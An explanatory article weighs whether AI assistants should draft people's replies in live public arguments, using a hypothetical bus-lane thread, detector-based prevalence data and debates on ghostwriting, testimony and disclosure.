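# Should AI assistants write a user's replies in live public arguments, and what should be disclosed?

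## AI help in a public argument, from proofreading to posting

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or agent, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that drafts text at a user's request. People use assistants for emails, schoolwork and complaint letters, and some now use them for replies in ongoing public arguments in forums, under news stories or in neighbourhood groups. Each reply appears under the user's name, and other people in the thread usually can't tell how much of it the user wrote. Some people regard this as ordinary help with writing, while others think it deceives readers, at least without disclosure. Disclosure means telling readers that AI wrote or substantially rewrote a text.

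Writing words that another person will publish as their own is ghostwriting, which human speechwriters did long before chatbots. A speech or an essay is finished when it reaches its audience, whereas a live public argument is a dispute, open to onlookers, in which the other side is still replying. The other participants mostly write their replies by hand, using their own time. Questions like "Where did you get that number?" and "Have you ever taken that bus?" are normal in a thread, and whoever asks expects an answer from somebody who knows what the earlier comment meant. A user who only half understood the paragraph they posted has to go back to the assistant to find out what it meant.

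### How much help

In the lightest form of help, the user writes the comment and the assistant corrects the spelling and grammar. The assistant can also reword the comment, keeping the user's points but changing many of the sentences. If the user provides only notes, such as a few points, a link or a grievance, the assistant can build a reply around them. The user can also paste in the opponent's comment and simply ask for an answer, which leaves the assistant to supply the arguments as well as the sentences. The most extensive form is unattended posting, where software reads the thread and replies without anyone checking first. Such programs have a trade name, "reply guy tools". Willison (2026) described their output on Twitter as banal commentary, often with a question attached that wastes even more of the other person's time.

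People who write with AI report lighter kinds of help more often than sending whole AI-written texts. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 US adult citizens that April, 54% said they never use AI tools to help them write. Among those who do, 45% had used them to reword sentences, 38% to write parts of a document or message, and 32% to revise a whole one. In the same group, 22% had sent whole AI-written texts after editing them, and 14% had sent them unedited, or about 6% of all the adults surveyed. The questions covered all kinds of writing, including work emails, and people may well behave differently in an argument.

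A user adopts a draft by reading it, agreeing with it and taking responsibility for it before posting, regardless of how much of it the assistant wrote. They can adopt a reply that an assistant wrote from scratch, or fail to adopt a light rewording. If the assistant changes "might delay" to "will delay" and the user misses it, they have posted a claim they never considered. Midtermist12, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, describes a careful approach in *Midtermist12's quick takes*, developing and drafting a post with AI while "reading, evaluating, choosing what to keep or cut" throughout. Readers have only the writer's word for that, and the word is sometimes false. The EA Forum (2026) reported in July that it had seen low-effort AI posts open with a statement that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text.

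If an assistant posts replies unattended, the user cannot adopt them as their own. Adoption is also almost impossible in a live spoken debate when a speaker reads an assistant's answers off a phone or hears them through an earpiece, because the speaker has perhaps two seconds to decide whether they agree.

On X, the platform's chatbot Grok answers users in public under its own name, so its posts are not ghostwriting. *@GrokSet* (2026) found that these posts drew 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than human posts in the same conversations. Part of the gap may arise because factual answers tend to end an exchange, but it is also consistent with people arguing less with something they know is a machine. People who reply to an AI-ghostwritten comment, by contrast, assume that a person wrote it.

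### A bus lane and eight requests

Suppose a town proposes to give one lane of its main road to buses, and residents argue about it in a public thread. One resident supports the plan and has an assistant open in another window. The resident makes eight requests:

1. Correct my grammar.
2. Turn my notes into a reply.
3. Write the strongest answer to this opponent.
4. Say I am a nurse who saw ambulances delayed. (This is untrue.)
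5. Leave out that the bus company pays me.
6. Write twelve replies in different voices for different accounts.
7. Keep answering for me overnight.
8. They say I use AI, so write a denial.

Each request is a separate case. The bus company's money, for instance, comes in only with request 5. Requests 1, 2, 3 and 7 differ mainly in how much of the work the assistant does. That matters little in the other four, which a determined resident could carry out without help, even the one with twelve voices, though an assistant makes them much quicker. Those four differ in which fact the other people in the thread get wrong.

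An AI label reveals who chose the words. Correcting grammar barely obscures this. Writing a reply from the user's notes obscures it more, and writing one from a bare instruction obscures it almost completely.

The strongest reply an AI assistant can draft may rest on a point about junction capacity that the resident had never thought of and does not believe. If the resident reads the draft, checks it and comes to agree, the reply expresses the resident's own view. Otherwise the opponent is spending an evening arguing against a position that nobody in the thread holds.

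Hiding the bus company's money is a small case of astroturfing, which means making organised or paid advocacy look like the independent views of ordinary people. This is true even if the resident typed every word of the comment. If an assistant wrote it, a label saying so would be accurate but wouldn't tell readers about the bus company.

The twelve replies misrepresent how many people are speaking. A sockpuppet is an extra account whose owner pretends it belongs to someone else, and a dozen of them can make one enthusiast's opinion look widely shared. Sockpuppets and astroturfing often occur together, but either can occur alone. The enthusiast may be unpaid, and a company can astroturf with real employees who each post once, under their own names, without mentioning their employer.

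When an AI assistant answers for a resident overnight, the opponent can't tell whether anyone is there. If the opponent writes at midnight to concede a point and ask about the school run, the message goes to a program while the resident sleeps. The opponent mistakenly believes a person is there, even if the resident sincerely holds the view and has no money at stake.

The nurse story is a lie about the resident's job and experience, whether the resident or an assistant writes it. Whether the denial is false depends on what it claims. If an assistant writes that the resident never uses AI, the statement is false because the resident is using AI to make it. But if the opponent guessed wrong and the resident wrote the disputed comment unaided, "I wrote that comment myself" is true, even if an assistant supplied that sentence.

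### How common AI-written comments are

Most estimates of how much online text comes from AI rely on detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text. Some of these estimates cover web pages in general. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) put the share of crawlable pages with AI-generated text at about one in four in August 2026, after correcting for the detector's errors. Without that correction, its estimate for the years before commercial language models was substantially too high. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) put the share at 10% of all sampled pages, including old ones, and 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Its detector scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). Pew counted every page scoring 0.2 or higher, which included pages that mix human and AI writing, so a stricter cut-off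 would have given a smaller number.

AI writing appears to be much rarer in Reddit replies than in the posts that open threads. The most useful current figures come from Pangram, a company that offers its AI detector as a browser extension. Between April and June 2026, users who had agreed to share their results supplied 1,002,627 posts that they had come across while scrolling through LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit. According to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*, the detector classed 98.1% of Reddit replies as human-written, while it classed 11.6% of thread-opening posts as AI-written. The gap persisted when Pangram compared posts and replies of similar length.

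The Reddit figure could be too high or too low. It depends heavily on the detector's false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags as AI-written. Pangram estimates this rate at one in 10,000, which would hardly affect the result. If the true rate on short, informal replies were one in a hundred, false alarms would make up about half of the 1.9%. However, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media for *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that he considers the data a lower bound, because people who install an AI detector are also more likely to mute or block accounts that post AI text. Pangram also excluded texts under 50 words, and many replies in live arguments are shorter than that.

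Reddit's rate is also low. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that Pangram classified 3% of texts on Reddit, 9% on X and 30% on LinkedIn as fully AI-written, counting both posts and comments of 50 to 250 words. PPC Land reported that LinkedIn's comments were slightly more likely to be AI-written than top-level posts of the same length, so the comment format does not itself keep AI out. Pangram suggests that people let AI speak for them more readily in professional settings, under their real names, than in casual or anonymous ones. It is therefore hard to guess the rate in a thread about a town's bus lane, where people use their real names but their careers are not at stake. Pangram also did not scan Facebook, where such a thread might well be.

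Earlier data from Reddit point to the same low level in argumentative communities. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined comments from 51 communities between 2022 and 2024. They used Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that compares the probability a small language model assigns to a text with the probabilities it assigns to slightly altered versions. The monthly share of AI comments peaked at 8.46% in r/teenagers and 6.33% in r/askscience. Discussion communities had the lowest shares, with a monthly high of 1.28% in r/politics in September 2023. The researchers suggest that people go to such communities to express their own views and so have less reason to use AI. Their method undercounts by design, because they flagged a comment only when the detector was at least 99% confident. They also kept only comments of 250 tokens or more (a token is a word or a piece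 of one), which left about 9 million of the 38 million they had collected and excluded most of the quick back-and-forth of an argument.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that machine-written comments fell by 5.7% after ChatGPT's release in communities where people go for information, relative to a control group of other communities. This result doesn't show how common machine-written comments were overall, because an equal rise in both groups would have appeared as no change.

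In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used two language models to sort users' messages by topic and purpose in 4.30 million chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025. Politics came up in 3.9% of conversations, and in those, users asked for information, drafts or help with documents far more often than they argued or stated an opinion. People do bring political writing to assistants, mostly as a task they want done. The data don't show how many drafts were posted in public threads, since political writing also includes petitions and letters to agencies. The conversations were also ones that users had agreed to release or had made public themselves, so they may not be representative.

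Unattended posting is the hardest form of AI help to count, because the platforms hold most of the evidence. LinkedIn says it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day (Fortune, 2026), and X announced that it had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate their replies (Search Engine Journal, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*). Those figures cover only what the companies caught, but an outsider's count on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, gives some idea of what gets through. Marginalia's *New accounts on HN 10x more likely to use EM-dashes* (2026) compared about 700 comments from newly registered accounts with about 700 recent comments in general. Em-dashes, arrows or similar symbols appeared in 17.47% of the new accounts' comments and 1.83% of the others. Chance does not explain a gap that size, and it is hard to think of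 a reason why new human members would use these symbols so much more than established ones. But the symbols don't prove that a comment was posted unattended, since plenty of people type em-dashes and a newcomer who has an assistant polish each comment would leave the same trace as a bot.

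## The view that drafting is ordinary help with a user's own speech

The case for letting people post AI drafts without a label starts from the idea, which almost everyone accepts, that a person may get help with wording. If the user adopts the draft, it states the user's own view, and the quality of the argument doesn't depend on who phrased it. Readers lose nothing, because they still get a sincere view and an argument they can judge for themselves, so the user wrongs nobody by not mentioning the assistant.

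Few people would object to help with wording. Knapp and Hulbert (2017), in *Ghostwriting and the Ethics of Authenticity*, point out that even extensive rewriting by an editor seldom counts as ghostwriting, because people still credit whoever wrote the original. William Seward, Abraham Lincoln's secretary of state, proposed flowery lines for the end of Lincoln's first inaugural address. Lincoln reworked them, and historians still treat the speech as his.

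Some philosophical work supports the view that users own the AI-drafted replies they post. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024), in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, argue that ChatGPT is not an author because it has no beliefs, cannot assert or promise anything and cannot take responsibility for a text. If they are right, no one asserts what a draft says until the user posts it. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that assertions always create commitments and entitlements between people. On that account, a resident who posts that the bus lane will speed up ambulances owes the opponent a reason, even if an assistant wrote the sentence.

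Journal editors reason in a similar way. The panel in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) judged AI help partly by whether authors could defend the result, not only by how much text was generated. The editors made responsibility a condition for using AI, but they still expected authors to be open about using it and to identify their own contribution.

The claim that an argument's merit doesn't depend on who phrased it is correct, since a figure for junction capacity is right or wrong whoever supplies it. But readers can't check everything, so they use the source to decide what deserves their time. In a post quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says that expert authorship of a text is itself evidence that its view is worth thinking about. This applies less to a thread full of strangers, and an assistant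 may well know more about junction capacity than most residents. In that case, knowing that an assistant wrote the comment would give readers reason to take it more seriously, so its origin is still useful to them. For a claim like "I waited forty minutes on Tuesday", readers have only the speaker's word, and *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) extends that worry to shared AI text in general.

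### Speechwriters and their audiences

Human speechwriting is the obvious precedent, and its best-known critic is the communication scholar Ernest Bormann. In a 1961 article that Knapp and Hulbert quote at length, he argued that audiences use a speech to get to know the speaker. If a candidate's speech reveals quiet humour and an incisive mind, "then he should be that kind of man". Bormann considered the speech a deceit if those qualities belong to the candidate's staff. He also thought it inconsistent to condemn ghostwritten university papers while accepting ghostwritten speeches from governors and presidents.

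Speechwriters themselves have given his argument some support. For *Ghosting Authenticity* (2011), Bruss interviewed Alan Perlman, who wrote for executives at General Motors and Kraft. Perlman recalled that people regarded the chairman of General Motors in the 1980s as a considerable intellect, and said that he had helped create that impression.

Most of the twenty speechwriters surveyed in *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession* (Świątczak-Wasilewska, 2024) reject Bormann's conclusion. They included writers for prime ministers, governments and businesses, and one called the objection "stupid". They have an obvious interest in the answer, but they defend the practice on the condition that the speaker owns the speech and delivers only what he or she fully endorses. This condition amounts to adoption, and some respondents saw an ethical problem when speaker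 and writer barely work together.

Świątczak-Wasilewska also discusses three assumptions that Matthew Seeger, another communication scholar, identified behind executive ghostwriting: that executives are too busy to write, that a ghostwriter is a specialist like an accountant, and that the audience somehow knows the speaker had help. The first two explain why a speaker wants help, but they don't show that listeners aren't misled. One of the surveyed speechwriters compared hiring a writer to hiring a surgeon, since nobody takes out their own gall bladder. The comparison leaves out that a speaker presents the writer's work as their own, which a patient doesn't do with the surgeon's.

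So the defence depends on what the audience knows. A president's listeners generally know that presidents use speechwriters, though even here there is room for doubt. Świątczak-Wasilewska cites the scholar Tarver's view that most speeches would lose much of their effect if the speaker closed by thanking the speechwriter. If listeners knew and didn't mind, the thanks should reduce that effect very little.

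Two surveys about company and political blogs are more relevant to forums because they covered comments as well as posts. Gallicano, Brett and Hopp (2013), in *Is Ghost Blogging Like Speechwriting?*, surveyed 291 public relations practitioners. Gallicano, Cho and Bivins, in *What Do Blog Readers Think?*, asked similar questions of 1,518 readers of blogs by companies, politicians and nonprofits. Both surveys asked whether undisclosed ghostwriting was acceptable if the named person supplied the ideas and gave final approval. The reader figures below are averages across the three kinds of blog.

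| What someone else writes | Practitioners who accept it | Readers who think it common | Readers who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on the named person's blog | 71.1% | 47.8% | 36.3% |
| Replies on the named person's blog | 56.3% | 60.6% | 37.5% |
| Comments on other people's blogs | 42.6% | 48.8% | 30.5% |

Practitioners support ghostwriting less as the writing gets closer to conversation. Readers are less supportive than practitioners throughout, and they like ghostwritten comments on other people's blogs least. Those comments are the closest example here to a reply in someone else's thread.

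The reader survey borrowed a rule from the ethics of photo editing that nobody is deceived if reasonable people expect the artifice. By that rule, it concluded that ghostwritten comments were not deceptive, though it advised against them on other people's blogs because so many readers disapproved. Calling them non-deceptive seems too generous, because readers can think ghostwriting is common without suspecting the comment in front of them. The questions were also about executives and politicians, who have staff. People have had little reason to suspect a ghostwriter when arguing with a neighbour about a bus lane.

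Assistants are changing that, and as more people use them, more opponents will expect an AI draft. Under the rule, undisclosed drafting then awkwardly becomes more innocent the more people do it in secret. People can also expect a practice without accepting it, as the table shows. Employees seem to make this distinction about their bosses. According to the University of Florida's *Employee Perceptions of CEO Ghost Posting*, most thought it common for someone else to write a chief executive's social media posts. They found it acceptable with clear disclosure and were less tolerant without it.

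Ordinary people were already using ghostwriters in disputes in ancient Athens, where Lysias wrote speeches for litigants. Like forum users, his clients were arguing against someone. But as Bruss notes, drawing on the classicist Carey, Lysias's lifelike portrayals of his clients helped conceal that a speechwriter was involved. The precedent therefore shows that people have long wanted such help, but not that the other side knew about it.

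### People who need help to be understood

Some people in public threads need writing help more than most executives, who could write a passable speech if they had to. A resident who learned English at forty may follow every point in an argument about a bus lane and still sound foolish next to a fluent opponent. Someone whose disability makes typing slow may finish a reply after the thread has moved on, and plenty of people write badly when strangers are attacking them. An assistant lets them make their case without being held back by how quickly or smoothly they write.

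Forum users make this case from experience. On one discussion site that restricts AI writing, a user said their mind works in an unusual way and Claude translates their thoughts into normal speech. They compared two of their comments in the same discussion. The one written with Claude had 13 upvotes, and the one written alone had 1. Two comments can't prove much, and a moderator replied that the unaided one was better. Another user there described their own prose as clunky and grammatically questionable, and said they would use AI for comments all the time if a convenient tool existed.

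The problem is worse for people who rely on communication aids. *I, Robot?* (2025), which concerns AI in such aids, cites earlier research in which users worried about seeming lazy or inauthentic if they relied on AI-generated responses. A compulsory label could make such a person choose between explaining a disability to strangers and being thought lazy or inauthentic.

Sarkar (2025), in *AI Could Have Written This*, uses "AI shaming" to mean condemning someone for using AI, accusing them of it without proof, or belittling work done without AI by comparing it to a machine's. People usually justify this by saying that AI output is poor, that it lacks creativity or that AI harms society. Sarkar thinks the deeper motive is class anxiety. He argues that educated professionals had long and expensive training in writing, that AI lets outsiders bypass it, and that shaming helps to exclude them.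 He compares the shaming to sumptuary laws, which reserved certain clothes for the upper ranks once merchants could afford them too.

This explains some sneering well, and it is worth asking who is in a position to look down on AI help. It is a weaker argument against disclosure. Sarkar allows that the usual complaints about AI may be true and justified, and a complaint can be correct even when its motive is selfish. His account is also mainly about professionals whose income is under threat, whereas an opponent in the bus lane thread who asks "did you write this?" may only want to know whether to spend the evening replying.

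Sarkar also reports that, in studies of personal communication, people accepted their own use of AI to draft messages but wanted automatic disclosure when others did it. This suggests that undisclosed drafting does take something from the reader, which should trouble those who think disclosure is unnecessary.

Fairness is a strong reason to allow the help. It is a reason to hide the help only if readers penalize people who admit to it, since a second-language writer could otherwise just add "translated with AI". The fairness argument is also stronger for some requests than others. Turning rough notes into clear English removes a disadvantage in expression. Supplying the arguments goes beyond that, but there is a fairness case for it too, because many companies have staff who write their executives' comments, and a resident arguing against one of them has no such help.

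### What a user must do to adopt a draft

This view depends on the user really adopting the draft, and a user can easily believe they have done so when they haven't. Knapp and Hulbert recount that during the 1920 presidential campaign, Warren Harding found partway through a speech that he disagreed with it and told the crowd, "I didn't write this speech and I don't believe what I just said." They also describe the chief executive of a $50 billion company who read out a speech she had never seen, because her speechwriter had finished it late, and then handled a lively discussion with the audience. She apparently knew her industry well enough to defend a text she hadn't read in advance. Someone else might read every line of a draft and be unable to defend any of it, so reading is necessary but far from enough.

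People can also approve a text without supplying its ideas. Of the 65 practitioners in Gallicano, Brett and Hopp's survey whose executive blogs were ghostwritten, 84.6% said the named author always approved the content, but only 27.7% said the ideas always came from that author. The group is small, but the gap is unsurprising because approving a text takes much less effort than coming up with its ideas.

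A moderator of the discussion site mentioned above says that when an assistant turns a rough draft into prose, it adds a great many "facts" through its qualifiers and connecting words. For example, the "so" in "The lane will help buses, so traders will benefit" makes a causal claim that may not have been in the notes. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) raises the related concern that generated text may not reflect what its supposed author intended, but accepts that spelling and grammar checks may be uncontroversial, especially for people working in a second language.

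A user's sense of ownership isn't a reliable guide either. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that paragraph-length AI suggestions improved writing but left people feeling less ownership of it, while sentence-length suggestions did not improve quality. *I, Robot?* reports that people often don't feel they own AI-generated text but still declare themselves its authors. People can feel little ownership of a text and still adopt it, as when they sincerely sign petitions they didn't help write. But a name above a comment is poor evidence that the person named has thought the comment through.

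Even a careful writer can badly misjudge a draft, as one forum user found. He dictated his posts, had Claude clean up the transcripts and then edited them himself. Two-thirds of the way through a long series, he said the results were about as good as his normal writing and that he hadn't noticed Claude adding or dropping any points. Later he reread them, found them basically useless and rewrote almost every sentence by hand. He mostly blamed himself, because his dictation had been too sketchy for difficult ideas and he had been reading as someone who already understood them. He didn't say that the drafts misrepresented his views, so this isn't quite a failure of adoption. But he had time to reread them after a break, which people in a live argument rarely do before posting.

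A workable standard for treating a drafted comment as the user's own would be that they have read every sentence, believe each claim as strongly as the draft states it, and can explain why in their own words. Requiring perfect understanding would also disqualify most comments people write themselves, since people often reread their own words and find they meant something else. The user may look up a figure when challenged, as anyone would, but they shouldn't have to ask the assistant what their own comment meant. If a claim turns out to be wrong, they should correct it themselves and not blame the software.

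Request 2, turning notes into a reply, can meet this standard fairly easily. Suppose the resident writes in their notes that buses sit at the lights for ten minutes and that a nearby town's shops survived a similar lane, and the assistant writes in the draft that bus lanes "consistently boost local trade". The resident can compare the draft with the notes, see that the claim about trade is new, and cut it or check it. If they do, the opponent gets the resident's points in better sentences and is mistaken only about who phrased them. The case for drafting without compulsory disclosure is strongest here.

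In request 3, the resident asks for the strongest answer to an opponent and has no notes to compare the draft with. Every claim is new to them, and wanting to win gives them a reason to agree with whatever sounds good. It may help to ask whether the same argument would seem convincing in the opponent's comment. If the draft relies on junction capacity, the resident needs to find the figure, understand roughly how planners measure it and delete whatever they can't explain. The remaining reply may be only two sentences long, but the resident can honestly call it their own.

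Even then, Bormann's worry applies. A confident paragraph on junction capacity makes the resident seem knowledgeable about traffic, and the opponent may start asking them for advice on the next junction. The resident could correct that impression without mentioning AI by adding "I looked this up today." The adoption argument doesn't cover a resident who posts the full draft unchecked.

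## The view that people in an argument are owed each other's own words

Some people object even to a draft that the resident has read, checked and come to agree with. They think the others in the thread want to know what the resident thinks, and that an assistant's sentences are a poor way to find out. This view also underlies the rules on AI text at Hacker News and LessWrong, another discussion forum. The LessWrong user TsviBT argued for it in detail in 2025, in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind an AI assistant. Testimony is a statement that the speaker personally vouches for and that listeners can hold them to.

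TsviBT starts from the idea that readers care about words mostly because of the thinking that produced them. Two identical texts can therefore differ in worth, even though readers see only the text. For example, two residents might each post "The bus lane will take out a third of the parking on the high street." One walked the street on Saturday and counted the spaces, while the other asked an assistant for a reason to oppose the lane. A neighbour has good reason to treat the two comments differently, and would get very different answers if they asked each resident how they counted.

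TsviBT next argues that generated text doesn't have the poster's thinking behind it, and concludes that nobody should share such text as if a person had written it, and that it is also unwise to read it that way.

On this account, people who state a claim in a discussion also imply that they mean by their words roughly what the reader would mean, that the claim is their real view, that they came to believe it for good reasons and that they will go on thinking about it if somebody asks. Other people then keep rough track of who has been reliable. They trust one neighbour about traffic and discount another who was wrong about the school closure. A poster who turns out to be wrong and says "that was only the chatbot" is trying to stop the mistake from counting against them.

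Testimony also lets people trace a claim to its source. In TsviBT's example, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, so David has only one witness when he thinks he has two. The same could easily happen in the bus lane thread if two residents who have never met ask the same assistant about junction capacity and post what it writes. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that language models will preserve the general patterns of human testimony more consistently than the identity of the source or the facts that would undermine a claim. If so, a drafted comment will sound like testimony but lack much of what a sceptical neighbour needs to judge it.

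TsviBT also doubts that anyone has a good reason to post a draft. If it contains something surprising that the user hasn't investigated, they don't know enough to post it. If they have investigated it, they can write something better themselves. If nothing in the draft is surprising, there is little reason to post it. The claim about people who have investigated is weak, because someone can understand a subject thoroughly and still write about it badly. TsviBT would rather have the bad version, since a reader can often work out what a struggling writer meant. A patient reader may do that, but a resident who learned English at forty can't count on patience from strangers who want to win the argument.

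### Whose testimony a draft is

The step about missing thinking combines two claims. The stronger one is that an AI's text has no mind behind it, so nobody is testifying. TsviBT also makes this claim, writing that an LLM's sentence is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". The weaker claim is that the text isn't the poster's own testimony, whatever produced it.

The stronger claim is hard to defend. TsviBT supported it partly by saying that a model won't run experiments, gain new information or correct itself. Commenters replied that models were already looking things up and correcting their own work within a task. Models do far more of this now. TsviBT answered that only investigation that leads to new and interesting concepts counts, but most human comments about a bus lane would fail that test too.

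Philosophers haven't settled whether an AI can assert things, either. According to *AI assertion*, an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. Models that have had only their initial training on text, without the further training called fine-tuning, fail the first condition. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) instead requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker. It also discusses the puzzle of why an airport loudspeaker announcement would be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes the same one.

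Nobody in the bus lane thread has to solve that puzzle, because the weaker claim is enough. One commenter on TsviBT's essay wrote that even if LLMs are genuinely minds, their output "is not your testimony". Another said that nearly the same objection would apply to hiring a human ghostwriter to expand a rough draft. A ghostwriter certainly has a mind, but a neighbour who asks the resident "What made you think that?" is still asking the wrong person. Readers take a comment as showing what the poster thinks. A ghostwritten comment may not show that, so posting it as one's own can mislead them, whether a person or a program wrote it. Improvements in AI don't weaken this version of the argument.

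The objection is a matter of degree, because a draft built from detailed notes reveals much of the poster's thinking. TsviBT accepts this, writing that the more a person changes the AI's text, the less the objection applies. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to post an unchecked answer to request 3 or let an assistant reply overnight. How strongly it applies to request 2 depends on how much was in the notes.

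### What effort used to show

Writing a careful reply used to take time, so it showed that the writer cared about the question and had probably thought about it. Economists call this a costly signal, which is informative because people who lack the quality it indicates find it harder to send or not worth the trouble. In an exchange with Midtermist12, who defends careful drafting with AI, another forum user argued that readers could once rely on a long, structured text to reflect some familiarity and effort, but can no longer do so when the text has an AI tone.

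The computer company Oxide describes the same loss in its guidance to staff. Readers work through a difficult passage because they assume the writer understood it, but if the text was generated, the writer may not even have read it. A commenter on Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, had no confidence that hard-to-follow passages in AI-written philosophy made sense, and realised how much they had always trusted human authors.

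The best measurements come from job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short contracts. They used a language model to score how closely each application engaged with the job. Before ChatGPT, raising that score by one standard deviation helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26. Workers who spent longer on an application scored higher and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job successfully. By 2024, the same increase in score helped only as much as a price cut of about $15. Among applications from the site's own AI tool, higher-scoring ones had taken less time.

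Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that on the same site the link between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52% after the AI tool arrived, and by 36% even for letters written without the tool. Some of the writers in the second group may have used ChatGPT instead. But employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and they seem to have started discounting everybody's letters. If readers of a public thread do the same, a resident who spends half an hour writing a reply will get less credit for it because other people use AI. Employers also gave more weight to past work on the site, which favours established workers. The equivalent in a thread would be readers giving more weight to people they already know.

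Readers of an argument aren't hiring anyone, though, and effort was always a rough guide. Cranks write at great length, and a resident whose disability makes typing slow may work hard on two lines. Effort may also still show in AI-drafted text. Cui and colleagues found that when workers spent longer editing an AI draft, they won the job more often, although the extra editing may not have been the cause. A user who spends an hour on a draft gives a true impression of effort, but quick drafts give the same impression, so readers stop trusting it.

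### The cost of twenty replies

Someone who uses AI drafts may also avoid work that an opponent writing without AI has to do. Suppose each writes ten replies of about 90 words. Cui and colleagues found that workers on Freelancer.com sent AI-drafted letters an average of 1.18 minutes after clicking the button to generate them, and sent more than three-quarters within a minute. That average is a rough estimate of the time per reply for someone who posts drafts with little editing.

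We have to assume how long people take to write a reply themselves. We assume 7.5 minutes, with half a minute to read the other side's comment, four minutes to think and check a fact, and three minutes to type 90 words at 30 words a minute. A careful user of AI drafts would spend the same time reading, thinking and checking, but would spend 1.18 minutes on the draft instead of three minutes typing.

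| How one side writes its ten replies | Minutes per reply | Minutes for ten |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 7.5 | 75 |
| Drafts posted nearly as they come | 1.18 | about 12 |
| Drafts with the same reading, thinking and checking as by hand | 5.68 | about 57 |

The person writing by hand spends 63 more minutes than the careless drafter, 18 of them typing and 45 doing the reading and thinking that the drafter skipped. A careful drafter saves only the 18 minutes, about as much as someone who types 75 words a minute would save. On these figures, most of the unfairness comes from skipping the thinking, and a user who really adopts a draft doesn't skip it.

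The result depends heavily on the assumed 7.5 minutes per handwritten reply. Before ChatGPT, the freelancers in Galdin and Silbert's study took an average of 1.47 minutes to read a job post and send an application of about 89 words. At that speed, the gap over ten replies would be only three minutes. But freelancers can reuse an old application, which is difficult when answering a neighbour's specific question. If a handwritten reply takes three minutes, ten take 30 minutes, compared with 12 minutes using an assistant.

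Longer drafts widen the gap, because a 300-word draft takes the user hardly more time than a 90-word one. Reading the extra 210 words at 240 words a minute adds nearly nine minutes for the opponent over ten replies. If each longer draft also contains two more claims that take two minutes each to check, the opponent needs another 40 minutes. The opponent then spends just over two hours answering replies that took the user 12 minutes. Patrick Lin, in a comment on Daily Nous, compares this to a Gish gallop, a debating tactic in which one side makes more arguments than the other has time to answer. He thinks it is reasonable for busy readers to avoid anything that used AI.

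Some people have always had more time to argue than others. A retired traffic engineer with a free afternoon can easily outlast a parent of three, and nobody calls that cheating. The advantage of having an assistant draft replies is more troubling because the opponent doesn't know about it. People stay up to answer a neighbour partly because they believe the neighbour is making a similar effort. If they knew about the assistant, they could stop, ask for shorter replies or use an assistant themselves.

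### Borrowed lines, checkable claims and mixed cases

People repeat other people's lines all the time, with or without AI. Fortune (2023) cites the Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, who held that words "taste" of the contexts in which people have met them, so speakers must struggle to make them their own. TsviBT's standard would condemn plenty of comments that people write themselves, and TsviBT seems content with that. In the essay, TsviBT admits to excitedly sharing the news that somebody had decoded the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an unknown script, and then learning that such announcements appear constantly. Repeating an unchecked claim is a fault whether it came from a newspaper or a chatbot. But readers often recognise a slogan and know how much weight to give it, whereas a paragraph from an assistant looks like the poster's own work.

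Another objection is that anonymous posters are just as hard to hold to account. But they can still answer questions about what they meant, and those who keep the same pseudonym can earn a reputation. An overnight program can answer questions too, but its answers don't show what the resident thinks.

This view has a real limit, because some arguments don't depend on testimony. A commenter on TsviBT's essay imagined a post containing only a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Anyone can check the number with a computer, so it doesn't matter who or what produced it. The commenter contrasted this with a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, which would be worthless if an LLM had made them up. Readers can also check some evidence in local arguments. If the resident links to the council's traffic count, the neighbours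 can read it and don't need to trust the resident.

Most comments in a thread fall between those two cases. "That junction can take 900 cars an hour" is checkable, but few people will check it late at night. Using one's own words also matters when a claim is corrected. Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* argues that when research contains serious errors, the researcher's methods need correcting. Similarly, a neighbour who shows that the 900 is wrong hopes the resident will be more careful next time. If the resident pasted the figure without knowing how anyone had arrived at it, they can learn little from the correction.

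Mixed authorship makes the view harder to apply. The commenter with the Collatz example was discussing a LessWrong post that its author had generated with Claude and then substantially edited. The commenter said two first-person passages, one of them about being online unsupervised as a teenager, were the kind that lose their value if a model invents them. The author then published the draft written before Claude was involved, which contained both passages word for word. After that, the commenter found it hard to decide whether the finished post counted as generated at all. Rules that sort whole comments into human and AI will often get such cases wrong. The author could show an earlier draft, which helped, and a resident who keeps their notes could do the same, though TsviBT would prefer to read the notes in the first place.

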